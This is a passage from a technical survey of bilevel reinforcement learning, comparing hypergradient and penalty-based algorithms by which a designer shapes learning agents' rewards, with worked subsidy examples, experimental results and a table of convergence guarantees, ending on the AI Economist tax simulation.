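The extra term favours reward models that lead the agent to produce pairs of trajectories whose ranking the model predicts well. Such a model might still not lead the agent to do what people want, since it could perfectly predict preferences between two bad trajectories.

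Still, in simulated robot tasks such as walking, opening a door and pressing a button, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than two established methods that leave the extra term out. After 500,000 steps, its agent could open the door, while an agent trained with one of the other methods was stuck. A program, not people, ranked the trajectories by their true reward, with some deliberate mistakes to make the rankings more like a human's.

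The main difficulty is the inverse Hessian. An agent with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so programs approximate the inverse's effect with iterative methods. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) tested the most popular of these, the conjugate gradient method, on 100 small neural networks. Its average error fell outside the middle half of the results, which suggests that it occasionally makes very large errors. A low-rank approximation of the Hessian was more stable. Prakash and colleagues also mention avoiding the Hessian by differentiating through every learning step the agent took, but this requires storing a copy of the agent's parameters for each step and can also be unstable.

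The Hessian may also have no inverse. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the agent has a unique best policy and that the Hessian's eigenvalues stay away from zero. A softmax policy with one score per action violates the second assumption, because adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

### Replacing the Hessian with the Boltzmann policy

When an agent's objective includes an entropy bonus, the designer doesn't need second derivatives, because the best response is the Boltzmann policy. If Q* and V* are the agent's optimal Q-function and value function, bonuses included, then

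$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_x\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\nabla_x Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_x V^*(s)}{\tau}.$$

V*(s) equals τ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) over the actions. Differentiating this shows that ∇V*(s) is the average of ∇Q*(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each one. An action therefore becomes more likely when the designer's change raises its Q-value by more than the average increase.

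If x affects only the rewards, the gradient of the Q-function is

$$\nabla_x Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\nabla_x r(s_t,a_t;x)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi^*\Bigr].$$

The formula has no term for changes in the agent's later behaviour because that behaviour is already optimal. RegretNet can hold the lies fixed for the same reason.

Suppose the designer sets a reward or penalty for each cell of a grid. The gradient of the agent's reward with respect to one cell's value is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise, so that component of ∇Q* is the expected discounted number of visits to the cell after the agent takes action a. The designer can estimate this by watching where the agent goes.

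If x also affects the transitions, the sum has a second term, γ^(t+1) V*(s_{t+1}) ∇ log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). It measures how much the designer's change moves the agent towards states that the agent values.

HPGD, the algorithm of Thoma and colleagues, uses these formulas to estimate the designer's gradient. It draws a state at random and an action from the agent's policy, then follows the agent for a random number of steps, about 100 on average when γ is 0.99. The random stopping replaces the discount factor. The designer doesn't need to know how the agent learned, as long as the agent's policy is close to optimal.

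In their Four Rooms test, an agent walks through a grid to one of two goals, moving in a random direction a third of the time. The designer wants it to pass through a particular cell and can put penalties on other cells, but these count against the designer's objective. HPGD found penalties that steered the agent through that cell on its way to the harder goal. A method that computed the exact hypergradient and the method that compares two trials succeeded only for the goal that needed little intervention. Thoma and colleagues think the noise in HPGD's estimates helped it escape poor local optima.

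Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, reach the same gradient by another route. V* is the solution of an equation that expresses each state's value through the values of the states that may follow it. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_x V^*=\bigl(I-\gamma P^{\pi^*}\bigr)^{-1}\,g,$$

where the matrix P^(π*) holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best response, and g contains the average reward gradient in each state. This formula also has an inverse, but one that always exists because γ is below 1. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can instead sample trajectories and add up the reward gradients. Yang and colleagues call this second version SoBiRL. It covers designers who change rewards, but not those who change transitions.

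On three Atari games and three simulated robot tasks that involved learning from preferences, SoBiRL scored higher than an adaptation of HPGD in five of the six. The gap was larger than the spread between random seeds in only one of those five, a walking task. An agent trained on the true rewards beat SoBiRL in five of the six tasks.

Yang and colleagues also measured how accurately the reward models predicted preferences in the game BeamRider. The model from the usual alternating procedure was right about 85% of the time and SoBiRL's about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although SoBiRL's agent scored higher. They explain that one part of the hypergradient fits the preferences while the other searches for rewards that lead to a better policy. But SoBiRL's higher score can't come from a more accurate model of preferences, and because the designer's stated objective here is to predict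 preferences, the score is weak evidence that the algorithm solves that problem.

### Moving the average to the designer's side

Suppose the designer's payoff is its own discounted reward. Let Q_D(s, a) be what the designer can expect to earn after the agent takes action a in state s. The response part of the hypergradient is then

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q_D(s_t,a_t)\bigl(\nabla_x Q^*(s_t,a_t)-\nabla_x V^*(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

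The difficulty is estimating ∇V*(s), the average of ∇Q* over all the actions the agent might take in s. Estimating it from trajectories requires seeing the agent take different actions in the same state. In a large grid the agent may visit a state only once, and in a continuous space it practically never returns to exactly the same state.

Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a short piece of algebra. Fix a state, and let X stand for Q_D and Y for ∇Q*, both of which depend on the agent's action. With averages over the agent's policy,

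$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X\,(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-\mathbb{E}X)\,Y\bigr].$$

The middle expression is the covariance of X and Y. Since 𝔼Y is ∇V*, the left-hand side is the expression above for one state, and the right-hand side has the same value without ∇V*. Kudo and colleagues call the difference X − 𝔼X the designer's benefit:

$$B(s,a)=Q_D(s,a)-\sum_b \pi^*(b\mid s)\,Q_D(s,b).$$

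The benefit of an action is positive if the designer earns more from it than from the agent's average action. The response part becomes the benefit times ∇Q*, divided by τ, so the designer changes x to raise the Q-values of actions with positive benefits. In the subsidy example at x = 1, the designer earns 2 from B and 0 from A, so the benefits are +1 and −1. The agent's Q-value for B rises one for one with the subsidy, and its Q-value for A doesn't change. The response part is (0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) × 0)/0.5 = 1.0, as before.

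The two forms differ when data are scarce. If the designer sees the agent choose once, and it chooses B, the designer's estimates of ∇V* and ∇Q* are both 1, so their difference is 0. Only the direct effect remains, and it has the wrong sign. With two visits, the estimate is non-zero only if the agent chose A once and B once, so on average it is half the true value.

Kudo and colleagues' form gives 1 × 1/0.5 = 2 if the agent chose B and 0 if it chose A, so its expected value is the correct 1.0 even with a single visit.

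The designer still has to know what it would have earned from the action the agent didn't take, but this is a single number for each state and action, which the designer can learn from earlier batches of data. ∇V*, whereas, has a separate entry for every setting the designer controls, so learning it gets harder as the number of settings grows. The two forms have the same expected value, so the convergence guarantee for HPGD also covers the new algorithm, BC-HG (Boltzmann covariance hypergradient).

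BC-HG assumes that the designer knows the agent's policy and value function. This is reasonable for a robot with a standard controller, but not for a household. The designer must also know τ, because the formula divides by it. If the designer in the subsidy example believed that τ was 2 instead of 0.5, it would estimate a response effect of 0.25 and a hypergradient of −0.25, and would cut the subsidy instead of raising it.

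### BC-HG's experiments

Kudo and colleagues tested BC-HG on a version of Four Rooms with 104 cells and one goal, where the algorithms learned from batches of 100. They ran each algorithm with its best settings and averaged the results over ten random seeds. BC-HG did better than the alternatives at all three regularisation strengths (0.001, 0.003 and 0.005). One alternative, a variant of HPGD, differs from BC-HG only in the form of the response term, so that form accounts for the gap between the two.

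The versions of HPGD without extra data performed worse as regularisation weakened. An agent with a small τ nearly always takes the same action in a given state, so the designer has few other actions to compare it with. At τ = 0.001, these versions placed no penalties. Penalties cost the designer money, and without a good estimate of how the agent would respond, the gradients contained only that cost. Thoma and colleagues found useful penalties at this strength, so the small batches probably caused the failure here.

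In a second test, the designer sets eight parameters for the insulation and airflow of a four-zone building, which change how temperatures evolve, and the agent controls two heating and cooling units. BC-HG reached the best result in the fewest iterations. HPGD, which had to learn a vector of eight gradients for each state, improved slowly or got worse with some settings. Ignoring the agent's response worked better here than in Four Rooms, because the designer and the agent both want stable temperatures.

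The third test is a game with three states, here called start, meeting and rest, in which the designer also takes actions. From the start, the agent earns 1 by going to either of the other states, but the designer earns 1 only if the agent goes to the meeting. At the meeting, the designer can be generous or stingy. If it is generous, the agent gains 2 and passes through rest on its way back to the start. If it is stingy, the agent loses 1 and goes straight back, so the next meeting comes sooner.

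If the agent's behaviour were fixed, the designer would always gain by being stingy. But the agent stops coming if it expects to earn more by staying away. Without discounting, the agent earns 3p in 2 + p steps on average in a round with a meeting, where p is the probability that the designer is generous. In a round without a meeting, it earns a reward of 1 over 2 steps. The agent earns the same per step either way when p = 0.4.

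BC-HG kept p at about 0.53, and the agent almost always came. The baselines ended at about 0.4, where the agent came only 47% of the time. One baseline ignored the agent's response, and the other used it to estimate values but not to update the designer's policy. By the same arithmetic, the designer earns about 0.40 per step with BC-HG and 0.21 with the baselines. The higher p loses the designer a little time in every round, but it leaves enough margin that an agent whose choices are partly random rarely stays away.

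In all these tests, an exact or nearly exact solver computed the agent's best response. Kudo and colleagues leave to future work the cases where agents respond imperfectly or the designer can't inspect their policies.

### Agents who can't represent the Boltzmann policy

The formula for π* assumes that the agent can choose any action probabilities in each state. A neural network of limited size may not be able to do this, in which case its best available policy differs from the Boltzmann policy.

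Suppose action B costs 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the other half, and the agent can't tell which kind of day it is. With a subsidy of 1 and τ = 0.5, the Boltzmann policy would choose B with probability 0.73 on low-cost days and 0.27 on high-cost days. The agent has to use the same probability on both, and its best choice is 0.5. The effect through the agent is then 1.0, but a designer who differentiated the Boltzmann policy would calculate 0.79.

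*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) presents the algorithm AHO (approximate hypergradient optimisation) for agents like this. The exact gradients of the value functions now include a term for the distance between the agent's policy and the Boltzmann policy, and that term prevents the step-by-step recursion that learning algorithms rely on. AHO replaces ∇Q* and ∇V* with two simpler quantities, W and U. W is the expected discounted sum of future reward gradients after a given action, and U is the average of W over the actions. The designer can learn both like ordinary value functions, with the reward gradient in place of the reward.

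In theory, W and U should come from the Boltzmann policy, but the agent can't play that policy, so AHO computes them from the policy the agent actually plays. In the example with two kinds of days, W is 1 for B and 0 for A, and U is 0.5. The response effect is then 0.5 × 2 × (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.0, which is correct.

In general the hypergradient has an error, which Saxena and colleagues bound by the mismatch between the two policies and between their gradients. More data doesn't remove this error, but a more flexible policy can. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the target error, excluding the error from the mismatch.

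AHO never calculates a Hessian, but its theory still assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the best response the agent settles on. Unlike PARL, AHO allows the agent to have several best responses, but the one it settles on must change smoothly with x, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that jumps between policies. The proof also requires the agent's return to satisfy a condition that rules out getting stuck at a poor policy.

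### Agents who must obey constraints

Constraints make such jumps hard to rule out. Suppose a delivery rider earns 2 on a fast, risky route and x, which the designer sets, on a safe one. A safety rule allows the fast route at most 30% of the time. If x is below 2, the rider takes the fast route 30% of the time, and if x is above 2, the rider never takes it. At exactly 2, every share between 0 and 30% is a best response. In larger problems, constraints can also start or stop binding as x changes.

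Saxena and Aggarwal therefore differentiate the designer's average payoff against their fixed learning algorithm, rather than the best response itself. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty weight on the constraint. It learns from sampled trajectories, so its output is random, but the designer's average payoff can still change smoothly with x.

To differentiate this average, they make x affect training only through probabilities. Suppose that the agent should receive a reward r(x), which always lies between −R and R. Instead of r(x), the agent receives either +2R or −2R, with probabilities

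$$\tfrac12+\frac{r(x)}{4R}\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12-\frac{r(x)}{4R}.$$

The average is still r(x), so the learning algorithm gets correct information, with more noise. The signals about the constraint get the same treatment.

Once all the random events of a training run have happened, the final policy is fixed, and x has no further influence on it. A change in x changes only how likely each run was. Let Z be the complete record of a run and θ(Z) the policy parameters at the end of it. The gradient is

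$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\nabla_x G(x,\theta(Z))+\bigl(G(x,\theta(Z))-c\bigr)\,S(Z)\Bigr],$$

where G is the designer's payoff, and S(Z) is the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the coded signals in the run. Subtracting the constant c doesn't change the average but reduces the noise, and Saxena and Aggarwal set it to the designer's payoff from the untrained policy.

For instance, a very crude learner might receive one coded signal about the net reward of action B in the subsidy example, and do B if the signal is positive. With R = 1 and x = 1, the signal is +2 or −2 with equal probability. After a positive signal, S is 0.5 and the designer earns 2. After a negative one, S is −0.5 and the designer earns 0. The average of payoff times S is 0.5 and the direct effect is −0.5, so the gradient is 0. A subsidy of 1 is therefore the best for this learner, whereas the best subsidy for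 the entropy-regularised agent was higher.

Saxena and Aggarwal's guarantee covers both levels. On average, the designer ends at a point where the gradient of its objective is small. The agent's expected reward is close to the best the constraint allows, and its expected violation of the constraint is small. Both errors have a floor that depends on how flexible the agent's policy is. The bound on violations applies to the average over training runs, so some runs may violate the constraint by more if others stay well within it.

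The guarantee requires that, for every choice the designer makes, some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. It also requires a simulator that can return to a state the agent has visited. The method suits a designer that trains the agents itself, because the agents have to learn from the coded signals.

The method needs a large number of samples. Halving the agent's permitted error multiplies the total by about 64, because three factors each become four times larger. Each training run is four times as long. The sum S contains four times as many signals, which makes the gradient estimates noisier. The bound on how sharply the designer's objective can curve is also four times larger, so the designer has to take smaller steps. Saxena and Aggarwal point out that these factors come from their construction, and that a better one might remove some of them.

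## Can the agents' optimality be replaced by a penalty?

A hypergradient method tracks the agent's best response as it moves. Penalty methods let the designer choose the agent's policy as well as its own variable, and charge the designer for whatever the agent would lose by following that policy. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, worked this out for agents who solve a reinforcement-learning problem. Their algorithm, PBRL (penalty-based bilevel reinforcement learning), solves

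$$\max_{x,\,\pi}\; F(x,\pi)-\lambda\,p(x,\pi).$$

Here π is the designer's guess at the agent's policy, and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty p is zero when π is a best response to x and positive otherwise. The designer improves x and π together, and π needn't be optimal during the optimization. RegretNet and ReMBo treat incentive constraints similarly, but here the method applies to the response form.

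### Two ways to measure suboptimality

The value penalty is the agent's best possible return minus its return under π:

$$p(x,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';x)-V(\pi;x).$$

This is the same quantity as the deviation gain. In the deviation form, the designer recommends π to the agent, but here π is only a prediction, and nobody tells the agent about it. Once the designer announces x, the agent plays a best response, so any deviation gain left in the solution means the prediction is wrong.

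The Bellman penalty looks at one decision at a time:

$$p(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[V^*(s)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)-\tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\Bigr].$$

The average is over the states where the agent may start. The Bellman penalty measures what the agent loses if it uses π for one decision and acts optimally afterwards. In the three-cell corridor from the first section, an agent that always steps left from the middle cell never gets a reward, so its value penalty there is 0.98. Its Bellman penalty is 0.18, because one wrong step only delays the reward.

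The Bellman penalty is easier to optimise because Q* doesn't depend on π, so for any fixed x the penalty is strongly convex in π and has a single minimum. But it requires a regularised agent (τ above 0) and an estimate of Q*.

Neither penalty removes the inner loop, because both contain the agent's optimal return, which changes with x. At each iteration, PBRL trains a second policy towards the best response to the current x, uses it to estimate the penalty's gradient, and then updates x and π together.

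This gradient has a simple form when the designer sets a reward for each cell of a grid. The derivative of the value penalty with respect to one cell's reward is the expected discounted number of visits to that cell under the best response, minus the number under π, and it involves no second derivatives. To reduce the penalty, the designer therefore raises the reward in cells that π visits more often than the best response does, and lowers it in cells that π visits less often.

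### The subsidy example

In the subsidy example, action B earns the agent x − 1 and the designer 3 − x. Let p be the probability of B in the designer's guess. For a subsidy below 1, the agent's best return is 0, so the guess costs the agent p(1 − x). The penalised objective is

$$p\,(3-x)-\lambda\,p\,(1-x)=p\,\bigl[\,3-\lambda+(\lambda-1)\,x\,\bigr].$$

If λ is below 1, the bracket falls as x rises, so the designer sets x = 0, assumes that the agent still chooses B, and reports a value of 3 − λ. With λ = 0.5 that value is 2.5, but a real agent with no subsidy picks A and the designer earns nothing.

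If λ is above 1, the bracket rises with x until x = 1. Beyond that point, the designer's payoff falls by the size of the subsidy. The solution is x = 1 and p = 1 with a value of 2, which is correct if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. The penalty can't represent an agent that breaks ties any other way, because at x = 1 both actions have zero penalty and the designer picks the one it prefers. Even if the agent could also choose the worthless action C, the method would still return 2.

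A moderate weight also removes the plateau that makes this problem hard for gradient methods. Suppose the designer starts with no subsidy and a guess that the agent never chooses B. With λ = 2 the objective is p(1 + x), so the gradient raises p first, then both p and x until they reach 1.

With λ = 10 the objective is p(9x − 7). At x = 0, raising p lowers the objective, and changing x has no effect while p is 0, so the designer stays where it started, with a payoff of 0. This happens for every weight above 3. The best solution is still x = 1, but a gradient method that starts from no subsidy won't find it.

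### How large is large enough?

Shen and colleagues prove that a weight of C/δ is always enough for the value penalty, where C is twice the designer's largest possible payoff in absolute value and δ is the suboptimality the designer will tolerate. For subsidies between 0 and 3, C is 6, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a weight of 600, although any weight above 1 works in this example.

The bound for the Bellman penalty grows only as the square root of 1/δ. With τ = 0.1 and the same tolerance, it is about 95. With these weights, a solution of the penalised problem also solves the original problem with the agent's optimality relaxed by at most the tolerance.

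Under further conditions, local solutions of the penalized problem are also local solutions of the original problem. For the value penalty, the designer must write the policy directly as action probabilities, and every state must have some chance of being the starting state. Then a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. The agent that must get two decisions right in a row shows why the second condition matters. If it always starts at the first decision and gets both wrong, correcting only one gains nothing, but if it sometimes starts at the second, correcting that one increases its reward.

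Large weights make the optimisation stiff, because the objective curves so sharply in some directions that only tiny steps are safe. PBRL's step size can be at most 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p bound how sharply the designer's payoff and the penalty curve. If the two constants are equal, a weight of 600 requires steps about 200 times smaller than a weight of 2. The number of iterations grows like λ/e, where e is the target for the average squared gradient. The bound on iterations also includes λ times the starting penalty, so the growth can be closer to λ² unless the designer trains the agent well before the first update.

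### What PBRL achieved

Shen and colleagues used much smaller penalty weights in their tabular experiments than their bounds would suggest. The first experiment used ten random games with 100 states and five actions each for a leader and a follower. The value-penalty version used λ = 2 and trained the follower for one step per update. The Bellman version used λ = 7 and ten steps. The baseline was independent policy gradient, where each player improves its own return and ignores the other's reaction.

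After 200,000 steps of play, the followers had found their best responses under all three methods. The leader earned the most with the value penalty, followed by the Bellman penalty and then the baseline. The value penalty did better than the Bellman penalty despite its weaker theory, and with an inner loop far shorter than needed for the near-optimal response that the convergence proof assumes.

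The second experiment tested learning from preferences on three Atari games. Shen and colleagues compared PBRL with the usual alternating procedure, using a program to label pairs of 25-step clips by their true score. Both methods received 2,100 labels for Seaquest, 9,000 for BeamRider and 5,900 for Ms. Pac-Man. They reached similar final scores on Seaquest, where the alternating procedure was less stable. On the other two games, PBRL scored higher and came close to an agent trained on the true score.

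Training was very sensitive to the coefficient on the designer's loss in the agent's update, which started at 0.001 and decayed. This coefficient acts as 1/λ, so the effective weight started at about 1,000 and rose. Shen and colleagues chose the coefficient by checking that the designer's loss stabilized, so a user would probably have to tune it again for each task.

They also point out that the inner problem in preference learning disappears when each clip is a single step and the regulariser keeps the agent close to a reference policy. The reward is then, up to a constant for each state, τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy. Substituting this into the designer's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models, except that the clips come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

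### A gradient from two nearby agents

PBRL's convergence guarantee is for the penalised problem and assumes gradients that don't come from samples. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, connected the penalty to the designer's original objective and counted samples. Their algorithm trains two copies of the agent. One copy learns the best response π*. The other learns π_λ, which maximises the agent's return plus 1/λ times the designer's payoff. The estimate of the hypergradient is

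$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x,\pi_\lambda)+\lambda\Bigl[\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(\pi_\lambda;x)-\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(\pi^*;x)\Bigr].$$

For the entropy-regularised agent with τ = 0.5 and x = 1, the true hypergradient is 0.5. The best response chooses B with probability 0.5. With λ = 10, the copy that puts a small weight on the designer's return chooses B with probability 0.599. The derivative of the agent's return with respect to the subsidy is the probability of choosing B, so the estimate is −0.599 + 10 × (0.599 − 0.5) = 0.39. With λ = 100, the estimate is 0.49.

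A larger weight λ makes the formula more accurate, but it also multiplies the sampling noise. If the designer estimates each probability from 10,000 plays, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.007. This adds an error of about 0.07 to the gradient when λ = 10. When λ = 100, the error is about 0.7, which is larger than the gradient.

This trade-off determines the sample count. The squared error of the formula is of order 1/λ², and the squared noise is of order λ²/n, where n is the number of samples per update. To reduce both to e, the designer needs a weight λ of order e^(−1/2) and about e⁻² samples per update. With about e⁻¹ updates, the total is e⁻³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. For e = 0.01, ignoring constants, this means a weight of 10 and 100 updates of 10,000 samples each, for a total of one million samples.

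The proof relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared slope of the objective to be at least a fixed multiple of its shortfall from the optimum, so that a learner following the slope can't get stuck at a poor policy. Gaur and colleagues assume this condition holds for the mixture of the agent's return and a small share of the designer's payoff.

The condition is hard to satisfy with one multiple for all policies. For the same subsidy agent, described by its log-odds of choosing B, the squared slope is about 0.24 times the shortfall when the agent chooses B 60% of the time, but only 0.0016 times the shortfall when it chooses B 99% of the time. Gaur and colleagues exclude such extreme policies by also assuming a minimum probability for every action. But Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement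 Learning*, give an example with smooth, positive action probabilities where the slope is zero at a suboptimal policy.

Their new method does not assume the condition. It uses a strong fixed regulariser to keep the agent close to a reference policy, and they prove that the agent's problem has a single well-behaved optimum near this policy.

It also removes most of the noise by estimating both copies from the same trajectories, suitably weighted. When λ = 100, for example, the two copies choose B with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. The designer can sample from the first copy alone and weight each choice of B by 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 to represent the second. Each choice of B then adds 0.02 to the difference between the copies, or 2 after multiplying by λ. The resulting estimate averages 1.0, the correct response effect, and has a variance of 1 for a single play. With separate samples for each copy,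 the variance would be about 5,000.

With this change, the method needs about e⁻² samples in total. On a small problem where Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal could calculate the true gradient, its average squared size fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, consistent with the theory. The method also earned higher returns than an adapted version of the 2025 algorithm on a simulated walking robot, over five random seeds. The guarantee covers only an agent that stays near the reference policy.

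### Agents who compete with each other

If two agents play against each other, neither has a best return of its own, because each agent's best return depends on the other's policy. For zero-sum games, Shen and colleagues replaced the value penalty with the Nikaido-Isoda function:

$$N(x,\pi_1,\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1'}V(\pi_1',\pi_2;x)-\min_{\pi_2'}V(\pi_1,\pi_2';x).$$

V is the first agent's return, and the second agent earns −V. The function is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating while the other's policy stays fixed. Suppose each agent shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If both show heads 60% of the time, the first agent earns 0.04 on average. It could earn 0.2 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.16. The second agent could lower the first's return to −0.2 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.24. The function is 0.4 here, and it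 reaches zero only when both agents show heads half the time.

Shen and colleagues ran a test with ten states and two competing agents, in which the designer could add a small bonus to the agents' rewards. With λ = 4, PBRL earned the designer more than a meta-gradient method over five random environments.

Zheng, King and Lu (2026) proved a guarantee for this approach with sampled data in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Their algorithm, PANDA, keeps four policies: a candidate equilibrium pair, and for each agent a best response to the other's candidate. It improves the best responses first, then moves the pair to reduce the penalised objective, and finally updates x. Entropy regularisation gives the game a unique equilibrium, so the designer doesn't have to consider which one the agents will reach. The penalty weight, the number of updates and the sample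 count grow as in the 2025 algorithm of Gaur and colleagues. PANDA's proof also assumes the PL condition. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this condition for the Nikaido-Isoda function alone, but its multiple shrinks with the square of the smallest action probability.

They tested PANDA on random games with five states and three actions per player. It gave the designer more reward than PBRL, a meta-gradient method, and a method that uses second derivatives, and came close to an oracle with exact hypergradients. They then varied the penalty weight λ. With λ = 1 the designer's reward looked high, but the agents were far from equilibrium, so the value was false, as in the subsidy example. With λ = 4 and λ = 10 the agents were almost at equilibrium, and the designer's reward was slightly lower with λ = 10.

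In a second test, a sentinel chased an intruder on a grid, and the designer adjusted the players' rewards to keep the sentinel out of six restricted cells. PANDA did this better than the baselines on both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 grid. All these results are averages over only three random seeds. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work games that aren't zero-sum, which can have several equilibria even with a small entropy bonus.

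### The guarantees side by side

In the table below, e is again the target for the average squared gradient of the designer's objective, and the counts leave out constants and logarithms. For PBRL, Saxena and colleagues list e⁻¹ iterations, treating the penalty weight as fixed. The table instead uses the e^(−1.5) listed by Zheng and colleagues, because the weight has to grow like e^(−1/2). SLAC is the algorithm from *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates the designer and the agent together and lets the entropy bonus fade during training.

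These guarantees, like HPGD's, are all for stationary points, not global optima. PBRL's is weaker still because it applies to the penalised objective, which can have a stationary point where the subsidy and the payoff are both zero.

| Method | Iterations | Samples | Finite spaces only? | Unique best response | PL condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypergradient** | | | | | |
| PARL | e⁻¹ | none given | no | assumed | yes, and an invertible Hessian |
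| HPGD | e⁻² | no total given | yes | from the entropy bonus | no |
| SoBiRL | e^(−1.5) | e^(−3.5) | yes | from the entropy bonus | no |
| AHO | e⁻¹ | e⁻² | no | not required | only a similar condition on the agent's return |
| **Penalty** | | | | | |
| PBRL | e^(−1.5) | none given | yes | from the regulariser | no |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | e⁻¹ | e⁻³ | no | not required | yes |
| SLAC | e⁻³ | e⁻³ | yes | from the entropy bonus | yes |
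| PANDA (two competing agents) | e⁻¹ | e⁻³ | yes | unique equilibrium, from the entropy bonus | yes |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | e⁻² | e⁻² | actions only | near a reference policy, from a strong regulariser | no |

For e = 0.01, the sample counts range from 10,000 to 10 million. AHO needs the fewest samples because its formula doesn't divide a small difference by a small number, so it has no penalty weight to balance against noise. The 2026 penalty method needs equally few, but only for an agent held close to a reference policy.

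The penalty methods also train a policy that no real agent follows, since it mixes the agent's interests with the designer's. A designer with a simulator can do this easily, but a government that can only observe households can't, so HPGD would suit it better.

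## What happens when the designer and the agents learn at the same time?

Dropping the inner loop saves the most computation. The designer and the agents act in the same simulated episodes and all update their policies after each batch of data. In the rough count for HPGD, 10,000 outer steps with 100 inner steps each required a million agent updates. With one agent update per outer step, the total falls to 10,000.

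Training the designer and the agents at the same time makes learning unstable. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), who trained a tax-setting program alongside simulated workers in *The AI Economist*, point out that each side determines the Markov decision process that the other faces. A new tax policy changes what work pays, so a worker's old habits may no longer be optimal. When the workers change their habits, the same tax produces a different level of welfare, so the designer's past experience becomes outdated too.

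The subsidy example shows how this can mislead a designer. Suppose the subsidy has been 1 for a long time, and an entropy-regularised agent with τ = 0.5 does action B half the time. The designer earns 0.5 × 2 = 1. The designer then tries a subsidy of 0.8. The agent hasn't adjusted yet, so the designer earns 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 and concludes that a lower subsidy is better. Once the agent adjusts, it does B only 40% of the time and the designer earns 0.88. A designer that keeps cutting the subsidy before the agent adjusts will make this mistake each time.

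### Letting the agents learn faster

The standard remedy is two timescales. The agents take large or frequent steps and the designer takes small or rare ones, so the agents stay close to their best response as the designer's choice slowly changes.

Suppose the agent closes a tenth of the gap to its best response at each step, and the designer raises the subsidy by 0.01 per step. Near a subsidy of 1, the agent's best probability of doing B rises by 0.5 per unit of subsidy, so it rises by 0.005 per step. The agent's actual probability ends up lagging the best one by about 0.05. If the designer moves ten times more slowly, the lag falls to 0.005. The lag is proportional to the ratio of the designer's speed to the agent's, so the designer can make it as small as needed by moving more slowly.

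When the agents learn much faster than the designer, the designer sees nearly the same response as after a full inner loop, provided that the best response is unique and changes smoothly with the designer's policy. Without the entropy bonus, the best response jumps, and agents that learn gradually can't stay close to it, however much faster than the designer they learn.

Slowing down also doesn't help a designer that follows only the direct effect of the subsidy, because it will still cut the subsidy to zero.

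### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues built a simulated economy called Gather-and-Build. Four agents move around a grid and collect wood and stone, which they can trade for coins or use to build houses. Each house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its labour. Without taxes, the agents specialise. The least skilled collect and sell materials, while the most skilled one buys materials and builds. The agents learn these roles on their own, and the roles lead to very unequal incomes.

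The designer, which the paper calls the planner, sets income taxes. Each 1,000-step episode contains ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner chooses a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which follow the US federal schedule of 2018. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the taxes and shares the revenue equally. The planner can see coins, materials and market prices, but not skills.

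Its main objective is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. Suppose two agents have 30 and 10 coins. Equality is 0.5, so the objective is 40 × 0.5 = 20. If a tax leaves them with 22 and 14, the total falls to 36 coins, but equality rises to 0.78 and the objective to 28.

A second paper by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), also called *The AI Economist*, extends the work and describes the training in more detail. A version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2022. The planner and the agents both use neural networks trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. All agents share one network, but each acts on its own observations.

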